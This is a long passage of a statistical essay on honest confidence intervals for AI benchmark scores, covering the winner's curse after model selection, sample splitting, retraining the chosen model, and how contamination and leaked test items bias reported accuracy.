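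The main argument against requiring conditional coverage is that it can make intervals very wide when the developer uses the same items for selection and inference. A conditional interval then has to allow for the possibility that a narrow winner is a much worse candidate that got very lucky, so it can become enormous when the top two scores are almost tied. Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof that the standard intervals of this type have infinite expected width, and they accept that unconditional coverage may sometimes be the more realistic goal.

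In the lecture notes *Selective Inference*, García Rasines considers conditional methods better justified in many situations but warns that they are less robust if the analyst has misdescribed the data or the selection rule. A developer who can't say exactly why one checkpoint beat another would have trouble using them.

Goeman and Solari (2024), in *On selection and conditioning in multiple testing and selective inference*, treat the selection, the conditioning and the final test as one method and prove that some method defined on the full set of hypotheses always does at least as well. Their result also covers data splitting. But it compares methods by their overall error control, so it won't persuade someone who wants a guarantee for the particular candidate that won.

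Which guarantee is better depends on who relies on the interval. The operator of a leaderboard that publishes hundreds of winners' scores might reasonably want 95% of the published intervals to contain the true score. A hospital that buys one of those models has more use for conditional coverage. The dispute matters most when nobody has set items aside, because a clean split gives conditional coverage without infinitely wide intervals.

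### Two meanings of "honest"

In statistics, "honest" is a technical term with two meanings. The older one appears in Li (1989), in *Honest Confidence Regions for Nonparametric Regression*, which is about estimating a curve of unknown shape from noisy data. In this sense an interval is honest if it has the stated coverage under every distribution that the assumptions allow, including the least favourable one. If $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of allowed distributions, the requirement for a selected candidate is

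$$\inf_{P \in \mathcal{P}} P(\theta_{\hat k} \in C_{\hat k}) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

where inf means the greatest lower bound, in effect the worst case. Kuchibhotla, Kolassa and Kuffner, in *Post-Selection Inference*, give a large-sample version of this requirement and a corresponding one for conditional coverage. Statisticians also call this property uniform validity.

Athey and Imbens call a model honest if it doesn't use the same information to choose its structure and to make estimates within that structure. They use one part of the sample to decide how to divide people into groups and a separate part to estimate the treatment's effect in each group.

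Their example is an algorithm that separates two groups only if the groups' average outcomes differ by more than some threshold. When it separates them, the observed difference is too large on average, as a winner's score is. In their simulations, using separate samples gave intervals with the stated coverage but left less data for each step.

An analysis can be honest in Athey and Imbens's sense and still produce an interval that isn't honest in Li's. Suppose a developer picks a candidate using 250 items and tests it on 250 fresh ones, and its true accuracy is 99.9%. With probability $0.999^{250}$, or about 78%, it gets all 250 right. The ordinary interval is then the single point 100%, which misses the true accuracy, so coverage is only about 22% even though no item was used for both selection and testing. The exact binomial interval avoids this by including every accuracy at which the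 observed result would not be too unlikely. Its coverage is at least 95% at every true accuracy. For 250 right answers out of 250, it runs from 98.5% to 100%.

An interval can also be honest in Li's sense without sample splitting. Suppose the developer scores twenty candidates on the same 500 items and computes an exact 99.75% interval for each. The chance that at least one of the twenty intervals misses its candidate's true accuracy is at most 20 × 0.25% = 5%. The winner's interval therefore has at least 95% coverage, whatever the candidates' true accuracies are and however closely their errors are correlated. The developer has used every item both to choose a candidate and to estimate its accuracy, which Athey and Imbens would call adaptive. The interval is wider as a result, extending about 6.2 points on either side of a score near 70% instead of 4.0. Leeb and colleagues make the same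 point about simultaneous intervals in regression, which remain valid even if the analyst picks the model by a foolish rule.

Below, "honest interval" has Li's meaning, with selection taken into account. An honest interval can still be uninformative, as one from 0% to 100% is. Honesty can also require much more data. In Li's problem, the size of an honest region can't shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes at least sixteen times as much data, compared with four times for an ordinary interval. For unknown curves, *Adaptive Confidence Bands* points out that the width of an honest band depends on the roughest curve the analyst allows, and that the width is essentially arbitrary because this assumption is hard to check. Benchmarks are easier in this respect because accuracy always lies between 0% and 100%, and for independent right-or-wrong items the exact interval requires no assumption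 about how bad the worst case could be.

### Why large samples are not enough

Pointwise validity is a weaker standard than honesty. It requires only that, for each fixed distribution, coverage approaches 95% as the number of items grows. This guarantee can be badly misleading after model selection.

Suppose one of twenty candidates has a true accuracy of 71%, the other nineteen have a true accuracy of 70%, and their errors are independent. With enough items, the best candidate almost always wins, and the ordinary interval has close to 95% coverage. With 500 items, one point is about half a standard error, so a weaker candidate often wins, and coverage is about 61%.

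With 50,000 items, the one-point lead is about five standard errors, and the ordinary interval works. But a lead of a tenth of a point is again half a standard error, and coverage falls back to about 61%. For any number of items, some lead is small enough to cause the same failure. The ordinary interval is therefore pointwise valid whenever one candidate is truly better than the rest, but it isn't honest. A developer who doesn't know the size of the lead can't know whether the benchmark is large enough for the interval to work.

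Leeb and Pötscher (2005), in *Model Selection and Inference*, argue that the corresponding belief in statistics, that consistent selection rules have no effect on later inference in large samples, is a myth. A selection rule is consistent if its probability of picking the right model approaches 1 as the sample grows. Kuchibhotla and colleagues trace the problem to parameter values where the choice of model varies a great deal from sample to sample, such as values around $1/\sqrt{n}$. In the benchmark example, these are leads about as large as the standard error, which developers should expect when they compare closely related checkpoints.

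Leeb and Pötscher prove in their 2006 paper that it is impossible in general to correct regression estimates by estimating how model selection distorts them. They consider the distribution of the estimation error, given the model that won. With enough data, a statistician can estimate this distribution accurately for any fixed parameter values. But at every sample size, any method, including resampling, has a substantial chance of being substantially wrong at some parameter values. The proof doesn't apply directly to leaderboards, where a developer might try to correct the winner's score in the same way. However, the bootstrap correction for SWE-bench Verified has a similar weakness when real differences are about as large as the noise.

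The impossibility result doesn't rule out honest intervals after selection. Kuchibhotla and colleagues explain that the result concerns a fixed target, the coefficients of the full regression model, which a smaller selected model may estimate with bias. If the target is the quantity that the selected model estimates, uniformly valid intervals exist under suitable conditions. Benchmark scores fall under this second case, because each candidate's score on randomly drawn items is an unbiased estimate of that candidate's own accuracy until someone uses the score to choose among the candidates.

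## Why a clean split gives a valid interval, and what it costs

A developer can keep a candidate's score unbiased by choosing the candidate on one set of items and scoring it on a separate set. In 1974 the statistician G. A. Barnard called this approach "one of the most seriously neglected ideas in statistics", a remark that Rinaldo, Wasserman and G’Sell (2019) quote in *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting for High-Dimensional, Assumption-Lean Inference*.

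A year later David Cox calculated how much efficiency splitting loses. Vovk (2020) restates the calculation in *A note on data splitting with e-values*. In Cox's example, an analyst has measurements from several groups, at most one of which has a true mean above zero. The analyst finds the group with the highest average in one portion of the data, then uses the rest to test whether that group's true mean is above zero. Cox compared this with a test that uses all the data for both steps and corrects for the number of groups. Splitting was about 80% as efficient. Cox also noted the drawback that two analysts who split the same data at random can get different answers.

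Cox's calculation covers one selection rule, whereas Rinaldo and colleagues prove a result for all of them. They split $2n$ data points at random into halves, let any rule $w$ make a choice using the first half, and compute an interval from the second. They require honesty in Li's sense for large samples, with one more worst case:

$$\liminf_{n\to\infty}\ \inf_{w}\ \inf_{P\in\mathcal{P}} P(\theta_{\hat k}\in C_{\hat k}) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

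Coverage must therefore hold under the least favourable selection rule as well as the least favourable distribution.

Most of their paper is about regression, but it also covers choosing the highest of many means, as a developer does with benchmark scores. They assume that the data points are independent draws from one distribution, that no candidate's scores have a variance too close to zero, and that extreme scores are not too common. The ordinary interval from the second half then has coverage of at least $1-\alpha-c/\sqrt{n}$, where $c$ does not depend on the number of candidates or on how the analyst chose among them.

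Right-or-wrong scores can't take extreme values, but their variance approaches zero when accuracy is near 0% or 100%, which is why the ordinary interval failed for the candidate with 99.9% accuracy. The exact binomial interval requires no condition on the variance, and its coverage never falls below the nominal level.

Rinaldo and colleagues also show why a developer can't use the scores that selected the winning model to estimate how much luck affected its score. They adapt one of Leeb and Pötscher's impossibility proofs from regression to the highest of several means. Even with normal errors and a fixed number of candidates, no method that reuses the same data can estimate the distribution of the winner's error reliably for all possible true means.

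### The argument and its five premises

The proof for a benchmark is short. It needs five things to be true:

1. The held-out items are a random sample from the population that the interval is about.
2. The held-out items are independent of everything that determined the chosen model, including its training data, the selection scores and the developer's decisions.
3. The held-out items are independent of one another or, if they come in clusters, the clusters are independent and the formula allows for them.
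4. The interval has its stated coverage for a model fixed in advance, at this number of items and whatever the model's accuracy.
5. The developer decides which result to publish before seeing any held-out scores, and publishes it however it turns out.

Let $S$ be everything that determined the chosen model, and let $H$ be the held-out items together with any randomness in the model's answers to them. Suppose that $S$ takes a particular value $s$. The chosen candidate is then a fixed one, $k(s)$. Because $H$ is independent of $S$, fixing $s$ leaves the probabilities for $H$ unchanged, so

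$$P(\theta_{\hat k}\in C_{\hat k}(H)\mid S=s) = P(\theta_{k(s)}\in C_{k(s)}(H)) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The inequality is just the ordinary guarantee for a model fixed in advance. Averaging over all the values of $s$ for which candidate $k$ wins gives

$$P(\theta_{\hat k}\in C_{\hat k}(H)\mid \hat k=k)\ge 1-\alpha,$$

which is conditional coverage. Neufeld and colleagues derive it in essentially this way. If an inferior candidate wins by luck, the interval is as reliable for that candidate as it would have been for the best one.

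A random split of a benchmark does not guarantee all five premises. SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 problems from 12 software projects. If problems from the same project tend to be hard or easy together, the developer should keep each project on one side of the split. Each side would then have about six projects, which is very few for estimating how much scores vary between projects.

The interval is also valid only if the target is accuracy on the population. When Xu and colleagues ranked systems on a random half of each of 14 benchmarks, the winner scored on average about 2.4 points higher on that half than on the other. Its score on the whole benchmark is midway between the two, so the held-out half understates that score by about 1.2 points. This isn't a flaw when estimating accuracy on the population, but a developer who cares only about the benchmark's own items should use the score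 on all of them.

The rule about publishing matters even if the developer tests only one model once. Suppose the chosen model's true accuracy is 70%, the held-out set has 250 items, and the developer publishes only if the score exceeds 72%. The score exceeds 72% about 25% of the time. In 2.5% of all repetitions, the score is so high that the interval lies entirely above 70%, and the developer publishes all of these. About one in ten published intervals therefore misses the true accuracy, instead of one in twenty. Testing several finalists on the held-out items and publishing the best would also be selection.

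### The choice can be informal

The proof doesn't depend on how the developer used the selection scores to choose a candidate. They can read transcripts, prefer a cheaper model, drop a candidate because they dislike its answers, or write a new prompt after seeing why the first twenty failed. They don't have to list the candidates in advance or keep count of them.

Rinaldo and colleagues insist that the guarantee hold for any selection method because real analysts plot data, remove outliers and switch between models, and a guarantee for one formal rule would leave room for unconscious bias. Conditional methods that use all the items both to choose a model and to compute its interval lack this flexibility, and Neufeld and colleagues consider them unlikely to suit a choice made through unrecorded exploration. The Bonferroni correction requires knowing at least the number of candidates. For a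 company that tries 27 private variants, a clean split would make that number irrelevant to the final interval, though outsiders would still need assurance that the held-out data played no part in the choice.

The developer doesn't have to choose the top scorer either. A company might choose the runner-up because it costs less to run, but the runner-up's score on the data used for ranking would still be biased. In the same split-half check by Xu and colleagues, the systems in second to fifth place had average errors of 1.1 to 1.4 points on the half used to rank them. A held-out score is unbiased for a system chosen from any of these places.

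Splitting requires item-by-item results. As Neufeld and colleagues point out, an analyst with only one number for each candidate has nothing to split, so a reader can't apply the method to a published table of scores.

### A wider interval

The developer with twenty equal candidates can choose a winner on 250 items and estimate its score on the other 250. The standard error of the winner's held-out score is $\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/250}$, or 2.9 points, so the interval extends 5.7 points on either side instead of 4.0. Its coverage is about 95%, compared with 60% (independent errors) or 85% (a correlation of 0.7) when all 500 items are used for both steps. The winner's held-out score averages 70%, while its score on all 500 items averaged 73.8% with independent errors. If the developer compares the winner with an equally good older model on the held-out items, the paired interval for the difference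 lies entirely above zero 2.5% of the time instead of 21%.

An even split leaves half the items for computing the interval, which makes it $\sqrt{2}$ times as wide as an interval that uses all the items and ignores selection. Kuchibhotla and colleagues give this factor as the maximum widening from an even split. The comparison overstates the loss of precision, since the narrower interval is not valid.

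A fairer comparison is with the Bonferroni interval, which uses all 500 items and has valid unconditional coverage. It extends 6.2 points on either side with twenty candidates and 8.3 with a thousand, while the split interval stays at 5.7. The two are almost equally wide with nine candidates, and Bonferroni is narrower with fewer. Rinaldo and colleagues find more generally that the width of an interval that covers all $D$ candidates at once grows roughly as $\sqrt{\log D}$, while the width after splitting doesn't grow with $D$.

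Splitting does not always make the point estimate more accurate. With twenty equal candidates and independent errors, the winner's score on all 500 items has a root-mean-square error of 4.0 points, compared with 2.9 for the held-out score. When the errors have a correlation of 0.7, the figures are 2.8 and 2.9, so splitting does not reduce the error. In the simulation that Xu and colleagues modelled on SWE-bench Verified, the uncorrected winner's error was 1.97 points, whereas a score of about 79% on 250 held-out items would have a standard error of about 2.6 points. A developer on such a benchmark would split to get an interval with known coverage, and would have to accept a noisier estimate.

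Splitting saves money on model runs. Running twenty candidates on all 500 items takes 10,000 runs, while running all twenty on 250 items and only the winner on the other 250 takes 5,250.

### A worse choice

Some candidates are usually better than others, and a developer who compares them on fewer items is more likely to pick one that isn't the best.

Suppose candidate A is 2 points more accurate than candidate B, and exactly one of them is right on 20% of items. A alone is then right on 11% and B alone on 9%. On 500 items, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

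$$\sqrt{\frac{0.20-0.02^2}{500}} = 0.020,$$

or 2.0 points. A's true lead is one standard error, so A wins with probability about 84%. On 250 items the standard error is 2.8 points, and A wins about 76% of the time. Because a wrong choice costs 2 points of accuracy, the average loss rises from 0.32 to 0.48 points.

Rinaldo and colleagues describe this trade-off by dividing the error into two parts. If $\hat\theta$ is the held-out score, then

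$$\hat\theta-\max_k\theta_k = (\hat\theta-\theta_{\hat k}) + (\theta_{\hat k}-\max_k\theta_k).$$

The first part is the error in measuring the chosen candidate, and the second is the accuracy lost by not choosing the best. Splitting keeps the first part small however large the number of candidates $D$ is. But for normal data with variance 1, Rinaldo and colleagues prove that any estimate of the best candidate's mean has a worst-case mean squared error of at least $2\log D/n$. This bound grows with $D$, so the second part must also grow in some cases, where splitting leads to a noticeably worse choice.

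*Does Data Splitting Improve Prediction?* (Faraway, 2013) separates the harm from model selection, parameter estimation and data reuse, and favours splitting when reuse does a lot of harm. On a benchmark, this happens when many candidates are nearly equal, but when one leads clearly, splitting mainly widens the interval. The developer may not know which case applies until they have seen the scores.

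### How many items to hold out

No split fraction is best for every benchmark. *Statistical inference after variable selection in Cox models* (2026) describes an even split as a frequent default, and Kuchibhotla and colleagues find no clear guidance on choosing the fraction. *Optimal Sample Splitting for Observational Studies* (2026) reports that the power of a test varied greatly with the fraction in one set of simulations.

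Cox's results, as Vovk reports them, show how the best fraction depends on the problem. The table gives the probability that the analyst both picks the right group and gets a significant result. The true lead is four standard errors, which would be about 8 points on the 500-item benchmark.

| Groups | Significance level | 20% of data for selection | 40% for selection | 60% for selection | All data for both steps |
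|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 80% | 75% | 57% | 92% |
| 10 | 1% | 54% | 64% | 53% | 82% |
| 10 | 10% | 60% | 79% | 82% | 95% |

Choosing between two groups is easy, so most of the data should go to the test. The analyst needs more data to find the right group among ten. A less strict test needs less data, which leaves more for selection.

The trade-off is slightly different for a developer who wants only an interval, not a test against a fixed standard. The next table shows four ways to split the 500 items for candidates A and B. The half-width is how far the interval extends on either side of a score near 70%.

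| Items for selection | Items held out | Probability that A wins | Average accuracy lost (points) | Half-width of the 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | 67% | 0.65 | 4.5 |
| 180 | 320 | 73% | 0.55 | 5.0 |
| 250 | 250 | 76% | 0.48 | 5.7 |
| 400 | 100 | 81% | 0.37 | 9.0 |

Using 400 items for selection instead of 250 raises the selected model's accuracy by about 0.1 points on average, but widens the interval by 3.3 points on each side. That would be a poor tradeoff for most published scores, though a team that only wants the best model might accept it.

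The developer can set the size of the held-out set by the precision the report needs. A 95% interval with half-width $h$ at an expected accuracy $p$ requires about $p(1-p)(1.96/h)^2$ held-out items. At 70% accuracy, a half-width of 5 points takes about 320 items and one of 3 points takes about 900. If too few items remain to choose a model sensibly, the developer has to accept a wider interval, write more items or use a method that doesn't split the benchmark.

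### Retraining the winner on all the data

A confidence interval from a clean split applies only to the candidate that was tested. Suppose a developer runs an automatic prompt tuner on 250 items and tests the resulting prompt on the other 250. To avoid wasting the held-out data, they then rerun the tuner on all 500 items and release the new prompt. The released prompt may be better, but it is a different candidate, so the interval doesn't apply to it, and no untouched items remain to test it on.

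Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) analyse this problem for statistical prediction in *Cross-validation*. Let $\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}$ be the held-out estimate of a model's error, $\mathrm{Err}_{\text{split}}$ the true error of the model trained on the first part of the data, and $\mathrm{Err}$ the average true error of models trained on the full amount. For linear regression under standard assumptions, they prove that the usual standard error satisfies

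$$\mathbb{E}[SE^2] = \mathbb{E}[(\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}-\mathrm{Err})^2] - \mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{Err}_{\text{split}}) - (\mathrm{Err}-\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Err}_{\text{split}}])^2.$$

Both subtracted terms are zero or positive, so the standard error is too small for this new target. One term arises because models trained on different samples differ in quality, and the other because the full sample usually produces a better model. The standard error is also too small for the error of the particular model the analyst refits.

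Bates and colleagues judge the shortfall too small to be a major worry in practice. Their simulations support this, but the intervals did worse on real data. On a set of crime statistics, 90% intervals from a split missed the error of the model trained on all the data 34% of the time with 50 observations and 25% with 100, well above the intended 10%. Bates and colleagues attribute this to the small samples, so refitting is probably not the main cause.

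The shortfall in coverage can be larger when the held-out set is larger. Suppose retraining doesn't change average accuracy, but accuracy varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. The accuracies of the tested and retrained models then differ by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. With 250 held-out items, the 95% interval contains the retrained model's accuracy about 92% of the time. With 2,500 items, coverage falls to about 71% because the interval is much narrower but the difference between the models is as large as before.

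To extend the interval to the retrained model, the developer has to assume something about how retraining changes accuracy. If it changes accuracy by at most $\delta$ points, widening the interval by $\delta$ at each end preserves its coverage. If retraining can't lower accuracy, the lower end remains a valid lower bound, but the upper end may be too low. The developer can't confirm either assumption from the held-out score alone.

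The developer could instead estimate the tuner's average performance, as Zhang and colleagues do for a tuner that runs with a given budget. A single split tests only one of the results the tuner might have returned, so it can't show how much those results vary. But as *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance* (2025) points out, it does give an estimate for one specific model that the developer can recommend to users.

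The simplest solution is to finish all retraining before testing on the held-out set. The developer can rerun the tuner on every item except the held-out ones, freeze the result, and test that version once. The interval then applies to the model that people will use, and the only drawback is that the held-out items are never used to improve it.

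## When the held-out items are not independent of the model

Sample splitting works because the held-out items had no influence on the model. This is no longer true if developers choose the model using all the items and split them afterwards, or if they train on some of the held-out items, often without knowing it. The confidence interval then no longer has its stated coverage.

### Splitting after the choice

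Suppose the developer picks the best of the twenty equal candidates on all 500 items and then reports its score on a random 250 of them. With independent errors, the winner's score on the 500 items averages 73.8% instead of 70%. On average, a random half of the items gives the same score as the full set, so the winner also averages 73.8% on the 250 items, and splitting after selection removes none of the 3.8-point inflation.

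To find the coverage, divide the error in the reported score into two parts:

$$\bar s_{250}-\theta = (\bar s_{500}-\theta) + (\bar s_{250}-\bar s_{500}).$$

The first part is the winner's error on all 500 items. It equals the standard error, 2.05 points, times $M$, the largest of twenty standard normal draws. The second part is the luck of drawing one half of the items instead of the other, and its variance is about

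$$\frac{0.7\times0.3}{250}\left(1-\frac{250}{500}\right)=\frac{0.7\times0.3}{500}.$$

This equals the variance of a fixed candidate's score on 500 items, so the second part is about 2.05 points times a standard normal draw $Z$ that is independent of $M$. In units of 2.05 points, the interval computed from 250 items extends $1.96\sqrt2$, or 2.77, on either side, so it contains the true accuracy when $|M+Z|\le 2.77$. Since $M$ has mean 1.87 and standard deviation 0.53, the sum has mean 1.87 and standard deviation 1.13, and the interval contains the true accuracy with probability about 79%.

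That is better than the 60% coverage of the ordinary interval from all 500 items, but only because the interval is wider (5.7 points on either side instead of 4.0). Discarding half the items adds noise without removing any bias, so the developer would do better to keep the score on all 500 items and put the 5.7-point interval around it, which would give about 95% coverage in this example. Reporting the score on just 50 items would raise coverage to about 92%, but the interval would extend 12.7 points on either side and the score would still be 3.8 points too high on average. If the candidates' errors have a correlation of 0.7, the late split raises coverage from 85% to about 90%, again without changing the bias.

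A developer who has already scored every candidate on every item can still make a valid split by dividing the items at random once, rerunning the selection using only one half, and reporting the new winner's score on the other. They have to accept whichever candidate wins, and the selection rule has to be mechanical, such as taking the highest score. If they have read all the results and choose by judgement, or have already dropped candidates that did badly on the full benchmark, the second half has influenced the choice.

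Otherwise the developer needs new data. *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026) describes an entry in a prediction contest with a public and a private leaderboard. Late corrections, chosen as the best of about 20, improved the public score by 0.0092 but made the private score 0.0003 worse. Rescoring them on a random half of the public data would, on average, have shown the full public gain.

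### Leaked items

Contamination is the presence of benchmark items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It can bias a score even if the developer trained only one model and tested it once.

Suppose that 5% of the items leaked, that the model always gets those right, and that it is 70% accurate on everything else. Its score averages 0.95 × 70% + 0.05 × 100% = 71.5%, which is 1.5 points too high. More generally, if a share $\lambda$ of the items leaked and the model's accuracy is $q$ on leaked items and $p$ on the rest, the bias is

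$$b=\lambda(q-p).$$

The number of items does not appear in this formula, but the standard error still shrinks as the benchmark grows. With $\Phi$ for the probability that a standard normal draw falls below a given value, the coverage of the ordinary 95% interval is about

$$\Phi\!\left(1.96-\frac{b}{SE}\right)-\Phi\!\left(-1.96-\frac{b}{SE}\right).$$

| Share of items leaked | Bias (points) | Coverage, 500 items | Coverage, 2,000 items | Coverage, 10,000 items |
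|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 | 95% | 94% | 90% |
| 5% | 1.5 | 88% | 68% | 9% |
| 20% | 6.0 | 12% | 0% | 0% |

With 500 items and a 5% leak, the interval extends 4.0 points on either side of the score, so it usually includes the true accuracy of 70%. With 10,000 items, it extends only 0.9 points around a score that averages 71.5%, so it usually misses 70%. Adding items narrows the interval but does not reduce the bias from the leak. The bias from the winner's curse, by contrast, shrinks at the same rate as the interval, so coverage stays the same.

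A random split doesn't help, since about 5% of the items on each side will have leaked. Selection can make the problem worse, because if the candidates were trained on different amounts of leaked material, the most contaminated ones are more likely to be chosen.

A developer who knows which items leaked can drop them, and the score on the rest is unbiased as long as the leaked items were no easier or harder than the others. If the developer knows only that the leaked share is at most $\lambda$, they can still correct the lower end of the interval by replacing $L$ with $(L-\lambda)/(1-\lambda)$. With a 5% limit, a lower end of 67.5% becomes 65.8%.

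Such a limit is hard to establish by testing the model. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared models' accuracy on original test items and on reworded versions. They checked the method on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. Training on the test items raised the gap between the two accuracies by 18.7 points on average, relative to a clean base model. But the smallest effect the method could reliably detect was 3.4 to 5.0 points, depending on the benchmark. A bias of 1.5 points would usually go undetected, yet it is large enough to make an interval based on 10,000 items miss the true accuracy most of the time.

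### Copies, shared sources and filtered items

Dharamshi, Neufeld and colleagues (2023) point out in *Generalized data thinning using sufficient statistics* that sample splitting fails when observations depend on one another, because the two parts are then dependent too. Benchmarks often contain such items. Suppose the developer selects on 250 items, and 20% of the 250 held-out items are near-copies of selection items. Suppose also that every candidate gets the same result on a copy as on the original. The winner's selection score is 5.4 points too high on average (1.87 × 2.9). Its score on the copies is too high by the same amount, so its held-out score is about 1.1 points too high (0.2 × 5.4).

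The developer can prevent this by splitting on groups, so that all versions of an item are on the same side of the split, but finding those versions is difficult. Some of the models that Xiao and Cheng analysed had trained on reworded test items. Comparing the original items with the reworded ones did not reveal this leak, because the models had memorised the new wording. Comparing the reworded items with newly written ones revealed a 33-point advantage.

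Translations of the same problem should also stay on the same side of the split. A developer who tunes a prompt on the English versions of MGSM's math problems and tests it on the French versions is testing on the same problems. But group splitting protects only against what the developer does after the split. If the whole benchmark was already in the model's training data, both sides are contaminated. This is a real possibility for multilingual benchmarks. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) collects audits of seven of them and lists most model-benchmark combinations as contaminated.

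For coding benchmarks, the natural group is the repository, or software project, because a prompt tuned on some of a project's tasks may contain advice that helps only on that project. Splitting by repository keeps such advice from raising the held-out score, but the groups are very uneven. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) reports that 850 of the 2,294 tasks in the full SWE-bench come from Django, a web framework. Splitting by repository also means that the score measures performance on unfamiliar projects. This suits a company that will use the model on its own private code, but someone who works on Django might prefer the score from a random split.

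Splitting items by date can deal with leaks into the original training data, because a model cannot have trained on an item written after its training ended. It may still have trained on an older problem that the item closely resembles, and a later version of the model may have trained on the item itself.

Splitting items by group or date does not help when the benchmark's makers chose the items because a particular model failed them. Suppose a model's chance of solving a task is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks, so it solves half of them on average. If the makers keep only the tasks it failed on one attempt, its recorded score on those tasks is 0%. On a new attempt it would solve a third of them on average, because some of the failures were bad luck. An equally good model with unrelated strengths would solve half of them and wrongly look better.

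*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) used a filter of this kind for the hard part of its coding benchmark. A task qualified if at least two of five model families failed it, and 51 tasks remained after expert review. GPT-6 Astra solved 46 of these and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 30, although the two tied on the other 591 tasks. If more of the hard tasks were selected because of Gemini's failures than because of Astra's, the filter produced part of that gap. Benchmark makers can avoid this problem by filtering with models they leave out of the comparison.

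Developers who know a test can also train on thousands of similar problems without using any of its items. The unseen items are still independent of the model, so an interval computed from them is valid for the model's accuracy on items of this kind. But a reader who takes the score as a measure of general ability will be misled. No split of the same benchmark can reveal this problem, so detecting it requires a different kind of item, preferably written by other people.

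### A leak or a different population

A private test set can be independent of a model and still differ from the public one. Its interval is then valid for the private set's population, which may not be the population that the reader cares about. This complicates the usual way of looking for leaks, which is to compare a model's scores on public and private items. The average gap has three parts:

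$$\mathbb{E}[\text{public}-\text{private}] = \text{leak} + \text{winner's curse} + (\theta_{\text{public}}-\theta_{\text{private}}),$$

where the last two terms are the model's accuracies on unseen items of each kind. A positive gap shows a leak only if the other parts are small.

The best-known early comparison took the third part seriously. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, to match the public benchmark GSM8K. Human annotators wrote them without help from language models. Zhang and colleagues matched the number of solution steps and the size of the answers, then checked the result in three ways:

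- People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones.
- Two models released before GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

The new problems therefore seem no harder than the old ones, and perhaps slightly easier. Even so, some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and the Phi and Mistral families scored lower on them at almost every model size. The leading models of the time showed little or no gap.

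The 8-point figure is the largest of many gaps, so chance probably inflates it somewhat. At 70% accuracy, the standard error of the difference between two sets of this size is about 1.8 points. The winner's curse could explain only a small part of such a gap, because choosing the best of twenty equally accurate candidates on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems inflates the score by about 2.4 points if their errors are independent and 1.3 points if their errors have a correlation of 0.7.

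Contamination doesn't fully explain the gaps either. Zhang and colleagues found that models which assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test problems tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. They suggest some developers had trained on similar problems or chosen checkpoints by their benchmark scores.

A gap can be misleading without such checks. On HellaSwag, which tests whether models can pick the sensible ending to a passage, Xiao and Cheng found that clean models scored about 21 points lower on reworded items because the rewording had made the items harder. They therefore subtracted the clean models' gap from the other models' gaps. *CleanScore* (2026) gives an interval for the gap between scores on public items and scores on independently written items that need the same answer and reasoning. It keeps this interval separate from the assumption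 that the two forms are equally hard.

Group splits can also change the population. *Beyond Scaffold Splits* (2026) tests models that predict the properties of drug molecules, using a split that keeps structurally unusual molecules for the test set. One property was present in 86% of the training molecules but only 48% of the test molecules. A model's lower score on such a test set is partly due to the different mix.

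Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, used dates to separate the two explanations. They changed the names, order and style of the code in the repositories behind SWE-bench Verified without changing what it did, and reworded the task descriptions. Four models' scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. The changes might have made the tasks harder for any model, so they repeated the experiment on tasks created after the models' release. Scores on those tasks held up, although the models needed more steps. This is good evidence that the models' scores on SWE-bench Verified depended on familiarity with the original code.

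*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming, makes a weaker comparison. It treats the gap between Claude Fable 5's reported scores on SWE-bench Verified (95.0%) and SWE-Bench Pro (80.0%) as a measure of benchmark inflation. But Pro covers more programming languages and has longer tasks, so a model trained without leaked benchmark data could show the same gap.

### Evidence from 2026

Some recent evidence of leaks doesn't rely on comparing scores. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four openly available base models, which have learned to continue text but have not yet been trained further as assistants. The paper gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let the model keep writing after it had answered. It counted another test item as leaked only if the model wrote out that item's complete question and reference answer, neither of which was in the input.

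Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a typo in one of them. It also reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA, a science test, and 80% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval, 0% of OpenBookQA and 0.8% of GSM8K.

The researchers then recomputed the scores, counting every leaked item as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's average fell from 78.0% to 76.5%.

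This correction tends to underestimate accuracy, because a model might have solved some leaked items anyway. In the earlier example with a 5% leak, it would give 66.5% for a model whose true accuracy is 70%. On GSM8K, it lowers ERNIE's score from 91% to 17%. Dropping the leaked items instead would give about 86%, but that may be too high, because ERNIE could have trained on problems that it didn't write out. The experiment proves that there was a large leak, but it doesn't show how accurate ERNIE would be on new problems.

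Xiao and Cheng found a much smaller problem with the rankings of 47 older public models. Rankings by the original and reworded items had a correlation of 0.997, which they attribute to leaks that raised most models' scores by similar amounts. That is reassuring for someone choosing between those models, but an interval for any one model's accuracy is still unreliable because the shared bias remains in its score.

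Two newer benchmarks that keep some items private show no sign of a problem. *GIM* (2026) compares ability estimates from public and private items for 47 model configurations. It finds a correlation of about 0.97 and no clear case of a model doing better only on the public items. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai legal questions, keeps 500 items private, with only one from each cluster of related questions. For 13 models, the public and private scores differed by at most 0.16 points on the benchmark's scale. *NitiBench+* will treat a much larger gap in a new model as evidence that the model trained on the public items, and it keeps 672 further items in reserve in case the private test leaks.

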